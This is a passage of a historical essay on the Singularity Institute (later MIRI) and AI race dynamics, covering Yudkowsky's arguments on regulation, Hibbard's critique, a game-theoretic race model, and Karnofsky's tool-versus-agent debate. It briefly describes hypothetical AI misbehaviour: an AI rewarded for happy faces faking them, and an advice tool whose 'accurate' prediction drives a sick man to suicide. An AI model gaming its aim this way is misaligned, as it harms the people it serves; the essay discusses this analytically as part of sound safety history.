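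This leaves out an obvious benefit of delay. More time helps with the theory, even if faster chips may not. If AI arrives ten years later and researchers spend those years on safety, more of them may know what to do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of today's race, includes this benefit. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

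Yudkowsky expected safety work to slow a project very little. He thought that even an all-out project would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness. A careful team would then do at most about 10 per cent more work than a careless one, a smaller difference than money or talent would make. Nobody had built such an AI, Friendly or not, so the ratio was a guess based on his own design.

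He applied the same reasoning to the controlled ascent, in which a self-improving AI pauses so that its programmers can catch up. The pause had to be short compared with the team's lead, or a careless rival would overtake them. A team might be able to spend a few months checking if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two weeks ahead.

He allowed for one situation in which safety would greatly slow development. With enough computing power, developers could breed an AI by directed evolution, generating vast numbers of programs and keeping the best, instead of designing one they understood. Friendliness might then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects in that situation, "but not a hundred". He gave no calculation, but if each project had a 2 per cent chance of skipping Friendliness,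 the chance that none skipped it would be 82 per cent with ten projects and 13 per cent with a hundred.

Today's developers use enormous amounts of computing power to produce systems that they only partly understand, though they do not use directed evolution to build their main models. Their approach is much closer to Yudkowsky's exception than to his main case, so his reassuring estimate of the burden of safety has little bearing on the companies now competing.

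### Why not a law, or a ban?

Yudkowsky argued against regulation on the grounds that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right. He thought a committee would overrule them with whatever it found plausible. Every proposal he had heard was for an unbreakable restraint in the style of Asimov's laws, and he expected lawmakers to treat the best features of his design, such as the AI's ability to revise its own goals, as loopholes. He thought a review board would help only if a leading project was less competent than the board, and would hinder all the others.

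He also doubted that anyone could enforce a good rule, because an inspector can check whether a program has a certain feature but not whether its programmers have been honest with themselves about their motives. He compared such a rule to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in self-contained parts. Programmers who understood the idea would already be doing it, and the rest would write code that only looked modular.

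Yudkowsky also rejected relinquishment, the proposal that humanity should give up certain technologies altogether. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued for it in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we", because some countries would ignore a ban on AI even if the United States and most others adopted one. As computers got cheaper, AI would come within reach of those countries, then of smaller groups, and eventually of one hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who hoped to halt computing worldwide should first try abolishing nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. A failed ban, he argued, would drive research out of sight and give the lead to people who cared less about Friendliness.

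He used a numerical example to show how fear of a risk can lead people into a bigger one. One policy has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding existential risk entirely and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk. The other carries a fixed 20 per cent risk. People who find every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer the first policy because it might avoid the risk entirely. But its total risk is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90), more than four times that of the second.

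The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion hardly depends on the 5 per cent chance of success. At 50 per cent, the first policy would still carry a 45 per cent risk, and it becomes the better choice only above about 78 per cent. The conclusion depends on the gap between the 90 and 20 per cent risks, which means that trying to avoid the risk and failing is far worse than not trying. Yudkowsky gave reasons why a failed ban would do harm, but no evidence that it would do nearly that much. If failure left the risk at 20 per cent, the attempt would lower the total risk to 19 per cent and be worth making.

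The conclusion also reverses if going ahead is as dangerous as a failed ban. If both carry a 90 per cent risk, even a 5 per cent chance of success makes attempting a ban worthwhile. MIRI now thinks that going ahead is extremely dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances.

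In 2001 Yudkowsky preferred what he called selective support, which meant choosing the technology that should come first and speeding up its development. He chose Friendly AI because it could help to defend people against nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. The policy suited a tiny organisation because every extra donor or convert helps a little from the start, whereas a law does nothing until its supporters have enough power to pass it. The Institute therefore ran its own AI project and tried to persuade other projects to adopt Friendliness.

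The worry about holding back the wrong people has persisted. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a version by the writer Scott Alexander, in which criticism of AI developers mostly discourages the careful companies and lets the reckless ones reach advanced AI first. This is a good argument against restraint that only careful companies observe, but a much weaker one against an enforceable rule that binds everyone.

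### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written a book on safe AI, thought the Institute had overlooked power. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accepted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But he expected the most powerful AIs to run on the $5 billion computers of wealthy organisations rather than the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. Those organisations would hire the researchers, buy their work or read it once it was public. Governments might seize it, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s.

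The owners would then decide what the AI valued. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Hibbard thought the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He thought only a strong public movement could force their owners to protect everybody's interests, and that it would need laws and an agency to monitor AI development. He had in mind rules like those that already stopped companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

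Hibbard also found gaps in the design that the owners could exploit. The Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so an organisation could define them to suit itself. The full definition of Friendliness could not be applied until the AI knew most of humanity well, and before then its programmers would choose the values that guided its learning. Finally, he objected that the design treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning. He thought reasoning grows out of sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the behaviour that earns it rewards.

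Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He saw "nothing to fight over" in the question of whose values an AI should have, because a developer who knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values would also know how to give it a set that fairly represented humanity. He found it hard to believe that anyone who understood the problem that deeply would use the knowledge for something as petty as profit. He described people competing to choose an AI's values as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because developers without that understanding would get an AI that did something quite different from what they had asked for.

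He admitted that the design was incomplete and that its missing definitions were alarming. But he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write them themselves. He also thought it was hopeless to force Friendliness on a developer who opposed it.

The argument about profit is bad because knowing how to build an AI that serves everybody does not make a person want to build it. Yudkowsky had recently stopped believing that a very intelligent machine must have good aims, but here he assumed much the same about very intelligent programmers.

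In the discussion that followed, Ben Goertzel pointed out that much of the disagreement was about speed. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give the public time to notice and regulators time to act. Yudkowsky was concerned with a hard takeoff, which would leave no time for either. He was willing to treat the problem of slower systems with powerful owners as a matter of ordinary politics.

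Hibbard also responded to the worry that regulation would let careless projects win. He argued that an outlaw project would have to hide its computers and experts, while the US government could fund a safe one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He was less sure about countries that refused to regulate, which he called a disturbing problem. He hoped that democracies would be richer and would develop advanced AI first.

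Yudkowsky then set a challenge that he said no supporter of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Hibbard produced a draft three days later. It would have required any learning machine capable of more than about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second to start with human happiness as its only reward, measured by software trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. The strict version allowed only a government project to build such machines, while a looser one allowed licensed private projects, with inspectors working inside their design teams.

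He proposed to start with the chips to catch cheats. Few companies can make chips, though almost anyone can buy them, so the law could require powerful chips to stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. Treaties would extend the system to other countries, with an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

The rule was poor because an AI rewarded for happy faces might find ways of producing the faces without the happiness (the smiley-face problem). The threshold is also out of date, since a single top AI chip can now do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. But the enforcement plan was good. Yudkowsky had asked for one enforceable regulation, and Hibbard had at least shown where enforcement could begin. AI developers still depend on chips that very few factories can make, which gives governments something to inspect.

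Hibbard (2006) returned to the subject three years later in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, Hibbard asked, how would it get others to use its design without government help? The policy of 2001 offered no good way to do this, because persuasion works only on developers who are willing to listen.

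### How the two forecasts turned out

Hibbard was right that very wealthy companies would build the most powerful AI. They own the leading systems, which vast numbers of people talk to. He was also right that the public would know years in advance that intelligent machines were coming.

Hibbard predicted that the public would be no more willing to accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power, and so far he has been wrong. On 29 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, as Gan points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day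 of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. In a 2001 email, reposted as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky had made the opposite mistake, forecasting a good chance that government would interfere and spoil the Singularity.

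Yudkowsky's forecast about developers was less accurate. In his reply to Hibbard, he thought it extremely implausible that anyone who wanted to use AI to take over the world could build anything cleverer than a thermostat, and he regarded building AI for profit as a sign of the same lack of understanding. Companies that need to make a profit have since built AI far beyond that. He was much more accurate when he warned in the same message that people who did not know what they were doing might succeed by brute force, given "truly insane amounts of computing power".

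Nobody can yet say whether he was right that accidents are the main danger, since there has been no catastrophe to examine. But greed can make accidents more likely, because a company hurrying to beat its rivals has less time to find its mistakes.

### The trouble with treaties

By 2010 the Institute was paying more attention to the race itself. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. The Institute therefore still put most of its effort into Friendly AI. This was a milder position than in 2001, when Yudkowsky had thought relinquishment practically impossible and attempting it harmful. The 2010 paper also recommends research on international cooperation and on how to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing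 to give up safety for speed might win.

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong compared such a race with the nuclear arms race. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs between 1945 and 1964, and a country that was slightly behind could still defend itself. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could put one country many generations of technology ahead and let it disarm all the others. An accident could kill people in every country, while most of the gains would go to the winner. The governments least worried about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

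Shulman and Armstrong concluded that countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to get. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which have many harmless uses. Inspectors would therefore have to watch scientists and machines across whole countries. Sanctions might not work, because a country that won the race by cheating could ignore them. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might eventually help to enforce safety rules, provided that those systems did not cause a catastrophe.

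These difficulties depend partly on the technology needed to build AI. If building a powerful AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips, as it does today, inspectors have much more to look for than Shulman and Armstrong assumed.

### A model of the race

Shulman and Armstrong then worked with Nick Bostrom on a mathematical model of the problem. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, published it in October 2013. MIRI's *New Paper* says Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at MIRI.

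*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

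Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
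- Its AI becomes more dangerous. This matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

With *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 1/5, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while the chance of disaster with five teams drops to 60 per cent.

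The result also depends on what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when enmity is at its maximum:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Teams without this information cannot react in either way. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's varies, but knowing everyone's can be safer when enmity is low and skill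 matters little.

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. If enmity between teams (*e*) is 0.5 and the importance of skill (*µ*) is 5, for example, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. But the exception is a poor reason to welcome more competitors, because at that level of enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk only once *µ* is nearly 4, when the risk is already down to about 5 per cent.

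The formula can reproduce Yudkowsky's remark about ten projects and a hundred. If *µ* is 10, *e* is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, then ten teams take full precautions, while a hundred run a 90 per cent risk of disaster. Yudkowsky had no such model in 2001, and other values of *µ* would change how many teams could compete before they began to cut precautions. Still, it shows how precautions that teams would accept in a small field can put them at too great a disadvantage in a large one.

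The model's biggest weakness is that each team chooses its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other. If the shared danger is low, both race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

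Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that can hide its latest capabilities can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Real developers watch each other and change their plans all the time, so the model is probably a better guide to the value of information than the 2013 result.

The warning about the number of competitors has held up better. In Gan's model, too, extra competitors generally make each company race harder. With three companies, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures come from an imagined scenario. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for everyone. This is a serious problem for selective support, which tried to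 win over developers one at a time.

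## How did outsiders judge the Singularity Institute, and what did it change?

The technology magazine *Wired* gave the Singularity Institute its first notable press coverage on 19 April 2001, the day after the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* came out. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) introduced readers to Yudkowsky, a self-described genius of 21 who had skipped high school and college because he thought the danger from AI was too near. It also quoted an essay in which he had put the Singularity ahead of humanity: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." The quotation is unlikely to have helped him interest scientists in friendliness.

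McCullagh asked AI researchers what they thought. One anonymous researcher answered, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said that friendliness did not concern him as a practical matter. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system would be so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

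Halevy was right that intelligent machines were a long way off in 2001. But the difficulty of building them is no evidence that making them friendly is easy. Developers can now build very capable systems, but still can't reliably make them behave as intended.

Yudkowsky complained to McCullagh that the article had too much about him and too little about the idea. A cognitive scientist would find nothing in it specific enough to judge, he said, such as how the AI's uncertainty about its own supergoals was meant to work. The Institute had no code because it had no money to write any, and he was exasperated that people got angry about this. Some fellow transhumanists were also critical. On the Extropians' list, Eugene Leitl told Yudkowsky that he sided with the anonymous researcher, and Adrian Tymes, who had once offered to help build part of the plan, agreed.

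The demand for code was reasonable, since Yudkowsky had told *Wired* that any fairly advanced AI project could easily implement the design. But the demand had no bearing on his warning that a superhuman AI might be dangerous, because people could assess that warning without a program to run.

### Money and followers

The Institute's move to California in 2005 brought it close to rich people interested in technology. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, joined its board of advisors in February 2006, just as his $100,000 matching offer was ending. That May the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University. It then held one every year until 2012, in San Francisco, San Jose or New York.

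*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports that about 600 people came to the 2007 Summit. Not all the speakers agreed with the Institute. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating in general, because world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that such figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II had cost about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far better computer now cost $1,149. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, wrongly predicted that human-like AI would "almost certainly" arrive within ten years, and quite likely within five. Bailey still left sympathetic to the Institute. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop people from building AI in secret, so he thought everyone should hope that the Institute built a friendly one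 first.

The Summit made only a small profit, so its main value to the Institute was the people it attracted. Some of them went on to build AI, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who spoke there in 2010 and founded DeepMind that year.

Yudkowsky found another audience through blogging. From 2006 he wrote on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 he set up his own site, LessWrong. Its core was the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well, which also made his case about AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that many of the Institute's visiting fellows first heard of it through LessWrong. In 2010 he began a novel-length work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. At least four of the Institute's major donors of 2013 had first heard of it through the story.

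By early 2011 the Institute was taking in $500,000 to $700,000 a year and spending about $500,000, its staff told Karnofsky (2011). Yudkowsky earned about $80,000. Thiel had given $250,000 of the past year's income, or 36 to 50 per cent of the total. That winter Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts up to $125,000. The Institute was no longer poor by the standards of 2001, but losing Thiel's support would have put it in serious trouble.

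### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson was a friendly but formidable critic. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated on *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could suddenly become more powerful than everyone else combined. Their posts later became a book.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders plan to collect a set of tools that improve one another, just as better machines can make better parts, which make better machines. They plan to work in secret and emerge so far ahead that they can take over much of the world economy. Hanson asked whether a sensible investor would give them money. He compared them with Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s invented the computer mouse and used its own software to get better at writing software. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, but his laboratory did not take over the computer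 industry.

Hanson thought that most progress comes from many small innovations, which people sell to and copy from each other, so a group that works alone has to do without nearly all of them. He also thought that an AI would need a vast stock of knowledge more than a few brilliant ideas about design. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2<sup>20</sup>), but he thought even this would fall far short of what one project needed to overtake the world. He still thought that machine minds might one day make the economy double in weeks or months, but he expected many owners to share in the growth.

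Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never improved the engineers' brains, which did most of the thinking. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would become better at making further improvements. He compared this with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, but grows exponentially if it sets off slightly more than one. He also argued that a modest change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects, because human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the Moon.

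The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that design matters, but much weaker evidence that one project would leave the others behind. Chimpanzees could not read human papers or hire human staff, whereas AI companies constantly read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. So far the leading developers have stayed fairly close together, as Hanson's view would suggest. He was less accurate about how AI would get its knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, while today's models learn from huge collections of text using quite general methods. Yudkowsky's feedback loop is weak until AI can do most of the work of improving AI, so whether one project would leave the others behind remains an open question until then.

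Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a related objection in 2008. He argued that some research has to wait for slow processes such as cell metabolism, however fast a machine thinks. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gives a reply from its media director, Michael Anissimov, who argued that a more intelligent mind could learn more from each experiment and run huge numbers of them at once. That would reduce the number of rounds of experiments needed, but each round would still have to wait for the cells' metabolism.

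### Karnofsky's case against the Institute

People kept asking Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about the Singularity Institute. In June 2010 he wrote on the blog of GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks that deserved serious discussion, but that he did not think the Institute was a strong choice for donors.

Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff the following February. They told him that they had no immediate plans for more money, though a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. He wanted to see impressive achievements first, such as patents or products. They replied that publishing anything generally useful for building AI might help someone else build an unfriendly one. He thought this overcautious, since people with unique insights into intelligence should be able to produce something harmless, like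 a better translation program. The staff also told him that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of their ideas and had found none.

Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) then corresponded about the Institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first phone call. Tallinn wanted more research on safety tools such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and in May 2012 he published his full case on LessWrong as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

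Karnofsky began by supposing that the Institute had built a superintelligence with a Friendly goal, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who had noted that after decades of proving codes secure, cryptographers still make mistakes in their proofs and in their definitions of security. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that nobody could do a trial run of this one.

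Yudkowsky replied that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those people would miss something. The question was fair, since Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), the Institute's executive director, agreed in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that Friendly AI was very hard, but said that not trying to build it would be even worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. This is a good answer only if there is no safer kind of AI to build, and Karnofsky thought there was.

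### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought that even a vastly intelligent AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver. A tool and an agent would both calculate which action best achieves some aim, given the data they have. The agent would then carry out the action, while the tool would only explain it to the user. Karnofsky said that a tool wants nothing and so has no reason to deceive anyone. People could experiment with it safely and even ask it how to make an agent Friendly, which might make all the Institute's earlier theory unnecessary. He accused the Institute of assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent, and so of encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

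Yudkowsky had three main replies. The most important was that a tool still needs a precise aim, and that a plausible aim can go badly wrong. Suppose an AI's aim is to give accurate advice that solves the user's problem. A sick man asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and it tells him that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

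He also argued that people could not check the advice. If an AI designs a protein to cure cancer, its users may have to trust the design without being able to verify it. Finally, he denied that tools were the obvious answer. Well-known AI researchers had proposed many solutions without suggesting this one, and plenty of ordinary software acts without human approval, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares in microseconds. He thought people trained in Friendly AI were the right ones to judge whether a tool would be safer.

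The story about the sick man shows that a tool can do harm through its user, but not that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, because a user can ignore advice or ask somebody else. This protection weakens as the advice gets harder to understand.

Muehlhauser added that incentives could lead developers to build agents rather than tools. Agents are more useful, so even if six teams are careful and build only tools, the seventh may still build an agent. A system administrator made the same observation in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. When one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act on the answer to save himself the trouble. AI companies have done much the same. Their first popular chatbots mostly answered questions, rather as Karnofsky had imagined, and the companies then let them browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks.

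Karnofsky had foreseen the argument about competition and had a strong answer to it. He argued that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would not slow the project down to apply a theory of Friendliness. Security measures would be needed to stop such people from launching the agent at all. The Institute never really dealt with this objection. Its own policy of winning over other developers had the same weakness, as Hibbard had pointed out.

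### Would the theory ever be useful?

Karnofsky also argued that the Institute relied on a very specific story about the future. He thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He argued that lesser AI systems might change the world so much before superintelligence arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that designing one at that point was a bit like designing Facebook before the internet. He also thought programmers might get friendliness without aiming for it, since they already judged a program like Apple's assistant Siri to be intelligent when it was helpful.

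Muehlhauser replied that the case for worrying about AI did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, because they are easier to copy and modify than people, but will not necessarily do what people want. He said research can improve the odds that they will, and should start early because it may take a long time. He described the Institute's future team as general experts on how AI might go wrong, who would change direction as the technology changed.

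The broader mission made the Institute's argument much stronger, but it also conceded a good deal. Yudkowsky had spent years defending the hard takeoff, and Muehlhauser admitted that the Institute's own research summary still described the danger in terms of AI improving itself. A team that will study whatever turns out to matter is also hard to prove wrong. Karnofsky answered that a broader mission called for more evidence that the Institute's staff were unusually good at something.

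His prediction about irrelevance was partly right. Hardly anybody uses the detailed designs of 2001 and 2004, but every large developer now faces the practical problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend.

### Was the Institute competent?

Karnofsky also doubted that these were the right people for the job, whatever the job was. Muehlhauser accepted a surprising amount of this:

| Karnofsky's complaint | What Muehlhauser conceded | What he disputed |
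|---|---|---|
| The arguments are weak | They were often vague | Nobody can answer every possible objection in print, and writing takes money |
| Few impressive people endorse the Institute | Generally true; it had not tried very hard | The leading AI textbook discussed its ideas |
| It avoids tests of its ability | It should test itself wherever it can | Commercial products would distract it from its mission |
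| Its staff overrate their own rationality | They often had, himself included | They were still more rational than most people, and success is a poor measure of rationality |
| It spends little time on AI research | True until then | It first had to find money and potential researchers |

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this reasoning because it would justify giving to almost anyone who promised enough. The Institute's leaders rejected it too, and said they did not think the chance was tiny. Karnofsky advised people who cared about existential risk to save their money for better organisations in future. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the Institute.

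In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this", and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Muehlhauser recalled that when he took over and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had no management experience himself. He read what experts recommended, asked people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. Several of his early improvements came straight from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

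One commenter suggested that if the Institute had ignored the standard advice on running a charity, it might also disagree with mainstream AI researchers because it had ignored the basics of their field. Another replied that many small charities take years to become professional, citing the early history of Wikimedia UK. The Institute's bad accounts don't weaken I. J. Good's argument, but poor management matters in a group that planned to build the most dangerous machine in history without making a mistake.

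### The theft, the sale and the new name

The worst failure of management had come to light in November 2009, when an intern, Amy Willey, noticed discrepancies in the accounts. Someone had stolen $118,803, equal to about 22 per cent of the year's budget of $541,080. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* attributes the theft to a former contractor, but Muehlhauser wrote of two former employees. In early 2012 the Institute won court judgments ordering both to repay everything, and by July it had recovered several thousand dollars.

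The Institute put Willey in charge of compliance and then of its operations. It merged its bank accounts so there were fewer to watch, and at least three staff members now checked them regularly, along with a treasurer who was neither an employee nor a board member. Karnofsky had complained that the Institute never properly explained the theft in public, and Muehlhauser's reply gave much of the missing explanation.

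Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Under him the Institute began publishing a strategic plan and monthly progress reports. It moved its training in rational thinking to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. Most of these changes were under way before Karnofsky's post appeared, so it probably sped them up rather than starting them.

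In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that ran courses on new technology, bought the Summit. The Singularity Institute did not disclose the price, but said that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of building a movement had been "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The Institute had just held a week-long workshop on a mathematical problem in Friendly AI with four participants, who judged the result to be worth one to three papers. It had also awarded Bill Hibbard, who had criticised it in 2003, a $1,000 prize for a paper on safe AI design and made him a research associate.

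The sale is also the main reason for the new name. Singularity University did not want people to confuse the two organisations, so the Institute agreed to change its name, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that it had deliberately chosen a general name after market research. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's work can change. The name also suited the turn towards technical research. A month later MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced a new website with the research on its front page.

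MIRI said its mission had not changed. Its formal statement of purpose for 2013 still included building, "as necessary", a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. Despite Karnofsky's critique, Open Philanthropy, the foundation he went on to lead, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

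## Which other organisations followed, and how did their aims differ?

By the time the Singularity Institute became MIRI in January 2013, academics at Oxford and Cambridge had set up research centres on the same dangers. Two American groups followed, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. MIRI's formal purpose still allowed it to build a superintelligence, but none of these four newer organisations planned to. The two British centres studied every way humanity might destroy itself. The Future of Life Institute wanted to win over mainstream AI researchers, and the Berkeley centre wanted to change what those researchers were trying to build.

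| Group | Founders and date | Stated aim | Method | Main funding | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | Nick Bostrom, 2005 | To become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" | Research across many disciplines | James Martin; later Open Philanthropy | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, 2012 | To study and reduce existential risks | University research and public lectures | Donors including the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Part of the university |
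| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Max Tegmark, Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, 2014 | To steer technology towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks | Conferences, open letters, grants and campaigns | Elon Musk; later Vitalik Buterin | More than 35 full-time staff |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | Stuart Russell and colleagues, 2016 | To "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems" | Technical research | Open Philanthropy | Held its tenth annual workshop in June |

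### Studying every existential risk

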